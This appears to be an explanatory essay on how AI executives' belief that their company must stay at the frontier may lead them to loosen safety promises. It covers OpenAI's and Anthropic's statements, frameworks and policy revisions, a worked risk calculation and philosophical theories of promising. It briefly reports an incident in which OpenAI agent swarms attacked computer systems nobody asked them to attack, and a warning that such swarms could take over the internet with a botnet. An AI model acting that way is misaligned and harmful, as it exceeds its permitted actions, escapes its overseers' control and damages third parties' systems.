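# Indispensability reasoning and broken safety commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic

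## The two companies, their safety promises and what counts as a lapse

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Their leaders have warned for years that such systems could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building them. They say that advanced AI is dangerous and that the world is safer if their own company is among the first to build it. Indispensability reasoning is the inference from these two beliefs that the company must stay in the race. Both companies have also made public safety promises and rewritten some of them. Critics suspect that indispensability reasoning led the companies to loosen these promises. Defenders answer that people who fear a technology are the most likely to handle it with care.

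### The founders and what they have said about danger

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in promised donations. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, Greg Brockman its chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever its research director. Altman is now chief executive and Brockman president; Musk and Sutskever have left. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and just as hard to imagine how much it "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Since nobody could predict when such a system would arrive, they thought it important to have a leading research institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". The announcement contains mild forms of both beliefs behind indispensability reasoning, but it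 doesn't conclude that OpenAI had to keep up with anyone.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, is its chief science officer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answered that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company could lower the risk across the industry "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He wrote this for the public, years after the founding, so it is better evidence of how he justifies the company than of what moved him at the time.

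On 30 May 2023, leaders of both companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Sutskever signed, as did Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Dario and Daniela Amodei signed for Anthropic. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action or mention a pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that Altman had faulted an earlier open letter, which called for a pause, for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

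The statements of 2026 are more specific. In July Kaplan signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies (the frontier is the level of the most capable current models). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list from 28 July, lists 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

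On 30 November, Altman wrote on X that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported. He and Brockman also published a company post in favour of limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The same post called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). That day, Amodei said that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first, and asked for a slower pace instead.

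The motives behind these statements are hard to settle from speeches. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) carried a photograph of him at the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Amodei has complained that such warnings bring accusations of hype and "doomerism". The record does establish that Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and both Amodeis are risk-concerned leaders, meaning founders or executives who have said in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while the evidence here for Kaplan is a signature.

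### Four kinds of promise

A commitment, unlike a warning, is a public statement that a company will do or refrain from something, on which others may reasonably rely. Some of the statements above are borderline. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI, as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. OpenAI called this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. But outsiders could not tell when either company's condition had been met, so they have little to rely on.

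The oldest of the firmer promises are in founding documents. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI said it would be a non-profit with no need to earn a return and would share its patents with the world. In the same paragraph as the patent promise, it said only that it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish, which is too loose a commitment to break in the way the patent promise could be broken.

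Both companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards the company must have ready. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

Executives also make one-off pledges. In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether the company follows its own safety practices. The commitment is unilateral, meaning it holds whatever competitors do. In November he reported that the work with the evaluators had begun and pledged that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

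The last kind of promise is a pledge to governments. In July 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic were among seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 twenty companies went further, agreeing to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight of the twenty that never published the safety framework they had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs.

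Voluntary promises matter this much because there is so little law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. California has moved somewhat faster. Since 1 January 2026, its Senate Bill 53 has required every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to one million dollars, though each company still writes its own framework.

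### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and Zhang and colleagues counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. The core commitment is that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place.

A company might set a capability threshold at, say, the ability to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI has set thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, and sorts the risks into levels such as High and Critical. Staff test each new model against the thresholds with question sets, longer practical tasks, or trials of how much better people do with the model's help.

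Anthropic's required safeguard for chemical and biological weapons is the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard. It consists of limits on who gets access, software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. Anthropic applied these protections as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but the company could not clearly rule it out.

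If the safeguard is missing, a pause commitment requires the company to hold the model back from release or, under the strictest wording, to stop training it. Anthropic had one until February 2026, when it rewrote the RSP. Even before then, the RSP had an escape clause, which lets a company relax a commitment if a competitor goes ahead without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace that clause to a footnote and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

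The weak point in this mechanism may be that the company itself decides whether the "if" has been met. It runs the tests, reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the line, and a "yes" can delay it by months. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic admitted its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, though it conceded on its policy page that the judgement was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). That decision was convenient for the company, but it still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was inconvenient, because it had promised one at an earlier launch.

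### Breach, unannounced weakening, open revision

A lapse is any shortfall from a commitment. The clearest form is a breach, where a commitment applied and the company did not carry it out. Anthropic has admitted several small ones. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. By Anthropic's own assessment, the danger was minimal in every case. It then lengthened the interval to six months, reasoning that rushed tests are worse. That is a fair reason, but the longer interval also means that the same delay would no longer be a breach.

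In an unannounced weakening, the company softens a text or a practice and tells nobody. Outsiders usually find such changes by comparing two copies of a text. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement on the day it came out, for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. In that copy, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "possible", with no note of an edit. One missing adverb in a statement of belief is minor, and the press release and the web page may have differed from the first day. Evidence of unannounced changes tends to be like this, so it rarely settles anything without a dated archive.

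An open revision counts as a lapse when it removes a duty before the duty takes effect. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, which listed threats that the standard did not have to withstand. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded sophisticated insiders generally and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic logged the change and called it minor. It applied ASL-3 for the first time later that month, so anyone who had counted on the older wording for protection against a skilled and dishonest employee lost that protection before it took effect. Revisions that add duties are not lapses. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust that appoints part of its board the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Not every lapse is blameworthy, and most of the argument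 is about blame.

### One change, two names

Suppose a company called Harbor publishes a promise in January that, before it releases any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, an outside laboratory will spend thirty days trying to defeat the model's safeguards. In June, when Harbor's own model is nearly ready, a rival releases such a model after a week of in-house tests. Harbor then posts a new version of its policy, with the change listed at the top, which says outside testing will last for "a period appropriate to the risk". It gives the laboratory six days.

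A critic will call this a broken promise, because the point of a fixed number was that Harbor would keep to it even when that became hard. Harbor will call it an update, because it announced the change, had never claimed the policy was final, and would have protected nobody by waiting another twenty-four days with the rival's model already on sale.

Deciding between them depends mostly on what happened in January. If Harbor presented the thirty days as its current plan, open to change, nobody had much reason to rely on it. But if its chief executive cited the thirty days to legislators as a reason to hold off on a law, a revision clause in the small print does not excuse him. Williams and Freund make a similar point about Anthropic, that many people took its pause commitment as binding despite the escape clause and the company did not correct them.

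The reason for the change also matters. If Harbor had found that nothing new turns up after the fifth day, a shorter testing period would serve the original purpose just as well. A rival's release is no evidence that less testing is enough. Harbor could also foresee in January that a competitor might move first, and it is hard to see what the promise was for if it did not cover that situation. It also matters whether Harbor already knew that its own model would cross the line, and whether it put any other protection in place of the lost days. The clearest test is whether Harbor would have made the same change if the rival had released nothing, though outsiders can seldom find this out.

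Harbor's side has a respectable argument in Williams and Freund's view that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave commitments in place that a company will not follow. Harbor's open edit is certainly better than secretly testing for six days under a thirty-day promise, but neither provides thirty days of testing.

### Looser promises or firmer ones

An executive who fears AI but thinks his company is needed at the frontier has a reason to break safety promises that a merely greedy executive lacks. In his view, any promise that slows the company also harms safety, because it lets people he trusts less take the lead. By this reasoning, he should break a promise exactly when it threatens the company's position, and do so with a clear conscience. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" here, since Anthropic has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but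 its lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example on the way.

One could also expect the opposite, that fear makes leaders keep their promises. A leader who thinks a careless release could kill people has more reason than his competitors to honour a safeguard, and staff who joined because of that belief will object if he doesn't. Both companies have made sacrifices that fit this view. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The companies themselves judged how large these sacrifices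 were. In the same November post, quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI asked for shared standards so that caution would not put a company "at a competitive disadvantage". Even thezvi, who does not admire the strategy, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

The two expectations could both be right, because they concern different comparisons. Researchers who score companies on their promises compare one company with another, and the risk-concerned leaders might well do better on that measure. The suspicion about indispensability reasoning concerns which promises a single company breaks. A firm could keep more of its promises than any competitor and still drop the few that would have made it lose its place at the frontier.

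## The argument step by step, from danger to a bent promise

An executive who breaks a safety promise to keep his company at the frontier relies on several claims that speeches tend to run together. Taken one at a time, they are:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous and could cause a catastrophe.
2. Someone will build it soon whether or not we do (the inevitability premise).
3. It matters who builds it first.
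4. The outcome is better with us at the frontier than with our likely replacement there (the safer-hands premise).
5. We can only affect the outcome from the frontier.
6. Keeping this promise would cost us our place at the frontier.

The first five claims support the conclusion that the company may race. Many people accept that and still expect the company to keep its word while it races. The conclusion that the company may bend its promise also requires the sixth claim and the view that a promise stops binding when its maker judges that breaking it would turn out better.

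### What each premise requires

The argument depends on AI being dangerous, because if AI were harmless, it would matter little who led its development, except commercially. But danger is also the usual reason not to build something, so the other premises have to be strong enough to make it a reason to build AI instead.

Altman made the case for inevitability to Musk by email in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The argument assumes that AI would arrive about as soon even if one leading company stopped. If stopping would delay AI by three years, researchers would have three more years to learn how to control it, and any comparison between racing and stopping would have to count those years. This premise is also in tension with the later ones, because the company must have too little influence to delay AI noticeably but enough to change how it turns out. Both could be true, since one firm's departure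 might slow the field by a few weeks while its testimony might shape a law that binds everybody. But a leader who believes both should be able to explain why.

Being first matters if the lead lasts, or if the first company sets a pattern that others follow. If three companies reach the same ability within two months of each other, the leader has at most two months to do something the others can't undo.

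The safer-hands premise compares a company with its likely replacement, which may not be the competitor its leaders fear most. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, most of its researchers, customers and computing capacity would probably go to OpenAI, Google and other American companies, not to an authoritarian government. Anthropic should therefore be compared with that mix of companies. A fair comparison also uses each company's safety record, though leaders may be tempted to judge their own company by its intentions and a competitor by its conduct.

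In *Two Anthropics*, the commentator Dubach (2026) sets out the reasoning behind Anthropic's "race to the top", which holds that a careful company must be at the frontier to have any influence. A frontier company can publish its safety practices, hire the best alignment researchers and speak to governments with authority. Rivals then see that the practices work and copy them. Dubach doubts this last step. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks do resemble Anthropic's, but the companies may have developed them in parallel under similar pressure from regulators. He also thinks that rivals have less incentive to copy Anthropic the more it competes with them for revenue and contracts. There are other ways to have influence, such as testing models from outside or working for a regulator. Racing has to be better than the best of these alternatives, not just better than doing nothing.

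The claim that keeping the promise would make the company lose its place is the most specific of the six and the easiest to check. It has to be true of this promise at this time, so a general fear of falling behind isn't enough to support it. Anthropic's decision to delay a training stage by at least six weeks suggests that even a company that reasons this way doesn't think every delay would make it lose its place.

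### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A careful lab has pledged to finish certain safety tests before each release. If it keeps the pledge, it has a 30% chance of leading the field, and the risk of catastrophe if it leads is 8%. If it breaks the pledge, its chance of leading rises to 50%, but the risk if it leads rises to 12%, because it skipped the tests. If the lab doesn't lead, a rival does, and the risk of catastrophe is *r*.

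The total risk is the chance that the lab leads times the risk if it does, plus the chance that the rival leads times *r*:

- Keep the pledge: 0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × *r* = 2.4% + 0.70*r*
- Break the pledge: 0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × *r* = 6% + 0.50*r*

| Rival's risk *r* | Total risk if the lab keeps the pledge | Total risk if the lab breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| 16% | 13.6% | 14.0% |
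| 18% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| 30% | 23.4% | 21.0% |

The two totals are equal when 2.4% + 0.70*r* = 6% + 0.50*r*, so 0.20*r* = 3.6% and the break-even point is *r* = 18%. If the rival is more dangerous than that, breaking the pledge lowers the total risk.

Breaking the pledge lowers the overall risk only if the rival's risk is above 18%, even though the lab with its pledge broken is safer than any rival above 12%. In 30% of cases the lab would have led anyway, and there breaking the pledge only adds four points of risk, which raises the overall risk by 1.2 points. In another 20% of cases, breaking the pledge puts the lab in the lead instead of the rival, which replaces the rival's risk, *r*, with 12%. To offset the 1.2 points, 0.20 × (*r* − 12%) has to be at least 1.2%, so *r* has to be at least 18%. If the rival's risk is 15%, the lab should therefore keep its pledge,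 even though it would be the safer builder after breaking it.

The argument also fails without the sixth premise. If breaking the pledge left the lab's chance of leading at 30%, the total would be 3.6% + 0.70*r*, which is 1.2 percentage points worse than keeping the pledge, however dangerous the rival is.

### Small errors and missing pieces

When the rival's risk is 20%, breaking the pledge lowers the total risk by 0.4 points. If a catastrophe means millions of deaths, that reduction matters a great deal, so a leader who believes these numbers has a serious reason to break the pledge. But nobody can measure a rival's risk to within a few points. Suppose the true figure is 16%, and the lab's leaders, who have competed with this rival for years and distrust its chief executive, estimate it at 20%. They would break the pledge believing they had cut the total risk by 0.4 points, when they had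 raised it by 0.4 points.

The lab could also be wrong about itself. Even if the rival's risk is 20%, breaking the pledge no longer lowers the total risk if the lab's own risk after skipping the tests is 12.8% instead of 12%, or if breaking the pledge raises its chance of leading to 45% instead of 50%. Errors too small to matter alone can also add up. Suppose the true figures are 19% for the rival's risk, 12.5% for the lab's risk with its pledge broken and 48% for its chance of leading. Each of the lab's estimates is off by two points or less, but the total risk is 15.9% if it breaks the pledge and 15.7% if it keeps it.

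A scrupulous lab can also err the other way, by thinking too well of its rival and keeping a pledge it would have done better to break. Arithmetic can't show which way real leaders lean; that takes psychological evidence. In some cases, though, no plausible bias would change the choice. If the rival's risk is 60%, for example, keeping the pledge leaves an overall risk of 44.4%, and breaking it leaves 36%.

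The model's worst simplification is probably that it treats the rival's risk as fixed, when competitors watch each other. If the rival sees the lab drop its tests and drops a few of its own, raising its risk from 20% to 21%, the total risk after the broken pledge is 16.5%, which is higher than if the lab had kept the pledge. If the rival would have copied the pledge had the lab kept it, the lab loses that benefit too.

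A rival that comes second will usually keep building, but the model also assumes that the race ends when someone leads. If a second-placed rival still carries half of its 20% risk, a lab that leads with its pledge broken faces 12% from its own system and 10% from the rival's, or 20.8% after subtracting the overlap. That is more than the 20% the model gives if the rival leads, so in this case winning the race doesn't help.

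Lost trust is harder to quantify. Legislators who have seen the lab break one pledge will trust its next one less, and so will competitors who might have agreed to a joint slowdown. The lab also has more than two options, since it could publish what it knows about the rival's tests or ask a regulator to require the same tests of both. The argument does leave out one reason to break the pledge. A lab that falls behind may lose the money and staff it needs for the next round, and with them its chance of leading later.

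### Arguments that resemble it

People often take indispensability reasoning to mean "if I don't do it, someone else will". In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish version of a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003) examined that excuse through the case of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but thinks refusing the job would change nothing. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or a gas-chamber guard could offer the same excuse.

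The scientist and the AI executive both argue that the work will be done with or without them. The scientist's excuse works only if a replacement would do the same harm, but the executive believes his replacement would do more. He therefore can't fall back on the scientist's excuse when his own argument is in doubt, because if it makes no difference who builds AI, there is no safety reason to be first.

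Glover thought that consequences should decide such cases, and that the scientist had usually forgotten some of them. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful research that the other applicants might not have done. He can also campaign against chemical weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Accepting the job will make colleagues who respect him think a little better of such work, while refusing on principle may make them think a little worse of it. Glover admitted that these effects can be too small to matter when the scientist is obscure and has a large family to feed, but added that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have mattered enormously.

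Altman and Amodei are more like Russell than like the obscure scientist. A man whose position at the frontier lets him shape laws and rivals' practices would also be heard if he announced he was closing his company because its product was too dangerous. He could reply that people would forget a refusal within months, while influence at the frontier lasts. That may be right, but he has to argue for this claim about the effects of a refusal.

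Glover's reasoning also applies to a company that says it speeds up the race only slightly. In his example, a hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits leave the villagers hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a few weeks is responsible for its share of the total acceleration.

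The closest case to an AI company's is from 1973. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagined George, a young chemist in poor health with small children, who is offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. George opposes chemical warfare. An older chemist tells him that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist is making the usual excuse, that the work will happen anyway, and adding that it would be in safer hands with George.

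George could do some good in that job by working slowly, which would hold back chemical weapons research. A safety-minded AI company says it does good only if it leads, which means working fast, and its presence probably speeds up AI, as Amodei accepts. So the company needs a much larger difference between itself and its replacement than George does.

Williams objected that weighing consequences ignores a special responsibility that people have for their own actions and don't have for the actions of others. Someone who takes this view might refuse to build dangerous AI even if he were sure that a worse company would take his place. Glover disagreed, and thought that a person who keeps his hands clean while others suffer for it is being possessive about his own virtue. He also separated judging an act from judging the person, so one could admire a founder who refused to build AI and still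 think the refusal was a mistake.

Indispensability reasoning also resembles choosing the lesser evil, and Williams gave the standard example of such a choice. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release the rest if Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim might be right to accept, but didn't think it was obvious. Jim knows what will happen either way, and the captives are begging him to agree. An AI executive only has estimates, and the public whose lives are at stake hasn't asked him to do anything. Jim's choice also doesn't affect how many captives the captain has taken, while a company that joins the race may draw in other companies and so help create the greater evil it wants to prevent.

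Two safety-minded labs both want to avoid catastrophe, but they compete because of what each believes about the other. Their situation therefore differs from the prisoner's dilemma, to which commentators often compare the AI race. In that game, the players care only about their own results. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

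Suppose, using the invented numbers, that there are only two labs. Each carries a risk of 8% if it keeps its pledge and 12% if it breaks it, but wrongly believes that the other carries 20% in either case. If both keep their pledges, or both break them, each has a 50% chance of leading. If only one breaks its pledge, it has a 70% chance. A lab that expects the other to break its pledge therefore has a 30% chance of leading if it keeps its own and a 50% chance if it doesn't, as in the first example, so it breaks its pledge. If both labs reason this way, the world faces a risk of 12% instead of 8%, and each lab believes that it has made things safer.

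But a lab that expects the other to keep its pledge does better, by its own estimates, to keep its own. Keeping gives a risk of 0.50 × 8% + 0.50 × 20% = 14.0%, and breaking gives 0.70 × 12% + 0.30 × 20% = 14.4%. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both players will cooperate if each is sure enough that the other will. The labs could both come to cooperate by making pledges that the other side believes, or by letting inspectors correct the mistaken 20% estimate of the other's risk. If each lab put the other's risk above 22%, it would break its pledge whatever the other did, and the two would be in something close to a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither wanted to win for its own sake.

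A company acting on indispensability reasoning usually behaves like one acting on plain commercial interest, so outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. Their behavior should differ when a competitor is clearly safer. A company that cares only about profit will try to overtake the competitor, while one that cares about who leads should be content to follow. Their behavior should also differ when a company could improve matters at its own expense.

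In November 2023, after dismissing Altman and before he returned, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the post of chief executive, or a merger with Anthropic. He turned down both. Dubach regards the refusal as the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to show that he cared about safety and was not merely building a brand. The refusal does count against simple ambition, but it is a slightly odd choice for someone who thinks he would develop AI more safely than his rivals, because he could have taken charge of the leading company and removed a competitor from the race at once. He may have doubted that he could control a company whose staff wanted Altman back.

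### What a promise gives the person who receives it

Even if all six premises are true and the lab has estimated every risk correctly, it doesn't follow that the lab may break its promise, because a promise is meant to limit the reasons its maker later acts on.

John Rawls argued in 1955 that promising is a practice with rules, and that a promise makes sense only within that practice. The practice's usefulness is a good reason to have it, but someone who has made a promise can't use that reason as an excuse to break it, just as a chess player can't change how his bishop moves in the middle of a match because he thinks the game would be better that way. In Rawls's view, someone whose only defense for breaking a promise is that doing so was best on the whole has not understood what a promise is. Rawls did allow an excuse when keeping the promise would have extremely severe consequences.

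On this account, breaking a promise is mainly a wrong against the practice, and so against everyone who benefits from it. T. M. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasted this with the view, which he holds, that a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. His principle appears in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). Roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing that they want to be assured of it, and you both understand this, you must do it unless they consent to your not doing it or you have some special justification.

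Safety promises fit this description well. Legislators and customers want assurance that a company will hold back a dangerous model, the company knows this when it publishes the promise, and they have not consented to a release. So the company needs a special justification for releasing such a model. Its judgment that a release would be better overall can't be enough by itself, since a company could say that of almost any decision it made in good faith.

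The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a promise gives its maker a reason to do the promised act and also a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it. For a safety promise, pressure from competitors is an obvious candidate for what to disregard. A company that promises to finish its tests and later cites a rival's release as grounds for skipping them is relying on a reason that the promise was supposed to exclude.

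Philosophers disagree about what a promise assures the listener of. Andrea Faggion (2025), in *Promises as protected reasons*, follows Raz's late work in holding that it assures the listener that the act will be done. Luca Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, thinks it assures the listener only that the moral situation has changed, which in practice would mean that the listener is now owed the act. Outsiders who doubt that a company will keep a promise under pressure can't be very sure of its conduct, but on Passi's view the promise can still give them a claim on the company and grounds for complaint if it falls short.

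A promise gives no assurance if its maker will break it whenever they judge that breaking it is better. Such a promise amounts to saying, "We will finish the tests, unless we decide at the time that it would be better not to." A listener could already have expected that much from a well-meaning company that had promised nothing. The promise may still be a useful sign of what the company intends today, but the listener can't plan around it. The company may abandon the tests when they become burdensome, which is when he needs the assurance.

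A binding promise can also change what a competitor does. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalled an idea he had as a graduate student, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He was thinking of bargaining, where a negotiator who can't retreat forces the other side to give way. In the example of the two labs, a lab that visibly bound itself to its pledge would not need to ask for anything in return. The other lab would work out that keeping its own pledge gives 14.0% and breaking it gives 14.4%, and it would keep its pledge too. If the first lab could drop its pledge at will, the other lab would expect it to do so, and both would break their pledges.

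Binding oneself doesn't always work. If the second lab put the first one's risk above 22%, it would race regardless, and the bound lab would have given up a 20-point chance of leading for nothing. Schelling's negotiator gains from being unable to move, but a lab that commits to a slower pace may be overtaken. This is a real reason for a company to be careful about which promises it makes, but a much weaker reason to break one it has already made.

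Someone who lets his own judgement override his promises also can't announce that rule. If a company declared that it would break any safety promise that threatened its position, nobody would value its promises, so the rule works only while it stays private. Glover, in his defence of judging acts by their consequences, was willing to accept a little secrecy of this kind, provided that the cases were few. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on his essay, raises the obvious worry about making such reasoning public, that people would use bad arguments of the same form to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. A leading AI company would face many such cases, because by its own account every major release affects who leads, and so the exception could apply to nearly every promise it makes.

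Williams doubted that one person's example would influence others much in his two cases, because Jim's situation is too extraordinary to copy and George is too private a figure. But Williams accepted that a bad precedent can have real effects, even when the people who follow it have misunderstood the original case. An AI company that breaks a pledge does so in public. Its few competitors face nearly the same decision every few months, and each can conclude that it too is the responsible one.

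### When a promise may give way

Nobody thinks that every promise binds in all circumstances, and companies have four respectable replies to the charge that they broke one.

The most common reason given for breaking a promise is that circumstances have changed. Rawls accepted that a practice such as promising assumes background conditions that nobody can spell out completely, and that a change in those conditions can release someone from his promise. It is hard to say which changes count. In the seventeenth century, Hobbes proposed a strict test for agreements between people who have no government to enforce them. One party may withdraw if he reasonably suspects that the other won't perform, but only if his suspicion rests on something that happened after the agreement, because a fear that didn't stop him from promising can't excuse him from performing.

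Hobbes offers AI companies only limited support for breaking their safety promises. No authority forces all of them to keep those promises, and a company that holds back has no guarantee that others will. But a unilateral commitment doesn't depend on anyone else's performance, so it is not the kind of agreement Hobbes meant. Any company, like the invented company Harbor, could also foresee when it made its promises that a competitor might move first. A new scientific result is a better excuse, because a company could not have known of it when it promised.

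Keeping a promise may also turn out to be harmful. Suppose a company has promised to wait thirty days before changing any safeguard, and on the second day its staff find that a safeguard teaches users how to make a poison. The company should fix it at once, and those who relied on the promise would agree, because the fix serves the purpose they wanted the promise for. Indispensability reasoning would justify much more than such a fix. It also appeals to harm, but the harm is that a rival might lead, and the people who relied on the promise may not believe it.

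Rawls's exception for extremely severe consequences is hard to apply in a field where the subject is always catastrophe, because a company can describe the consequences of keeping any promise as extremely severe. The exception distinguishes between cases only if it depends on how much difference the promise makes, and how clearly. In the first example, where the rival's risk is 60%, keeping the pledge is 8.4 points more dangerous than breaking it, and the lab could show its figures to outsiders, who would probably reach the same verdict with their own. With a rival at 20%, the difference is 0.4 points and depends entirely on whose estimates one uses. A company could fairly rely on the exception in the first case, but in the second it would be asking the public to trust its private judgement, and the promise was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

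Scanlon's other exception, consent, is less demanding than it sounds. A company that wants to be released from a safety promise could publish its reasons while the promise still holds, invite the regulators and outside experts who relied on it to object, and wait for their answers. The release would be imperfect because the public as a whole can't consent, but at least someone other than the company would decide whether the change is justified. If the company can't wait that long because a competitor is about to release a model, it should be able to explain why it couldn't give earlier warning.

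The last reply is that the promise was conditional from the start. A company that uses an escape clause written into its promise does not break its word. It has given less assurance, but it has been honest about how much. The wording of the condition matters because outsiders can check whether a competitor has released a certain kind of model, but not whether the company thinks holding back has become unhelpful. A promise with the second kind of condition is close to the empty promise to decide at the time. Anthropic's escape clause and its later removal of the pause commitment raise the question of which kind of condition it had written, and how many people had noticed.

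Companies also write their own rules for amending their safety frameworks, which places another kind of condition on their promises. Hobbes thought that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". This objection shouldn't apply to a company that has made a promise to the public, because it is bound to somebody else. But if the company can change the promise at any time by posting a new version, without needing any outsider's agreement, it is hard to say how its position differs from that of someone who has made a promise to himself.

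Scanlon himself discussed a problem that frequent changes raise for theories that rest on expectation. He imagined a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. If promises bind only because of the expectations they create, the friend's unreliability frees him from his obligation, but few people will accept that he owes nothing. If a company revises its safety promises every few months, informed people might in time all stop relying on them, and it would be strange to count their disbelief against them.

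## The claim that powerful AI will be built anyway

A company that loosens a safety promise because of its competitors assumes that those competitors will build powerful AI whatever the company does. Altman believed this before he co-founded OpenAI.

### Altman's email and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He thought that, since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which might attract many of the fifty or so best researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*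 reproduces the exchange from the court documents of Musk v. Altman, a 2024 lawsuit.

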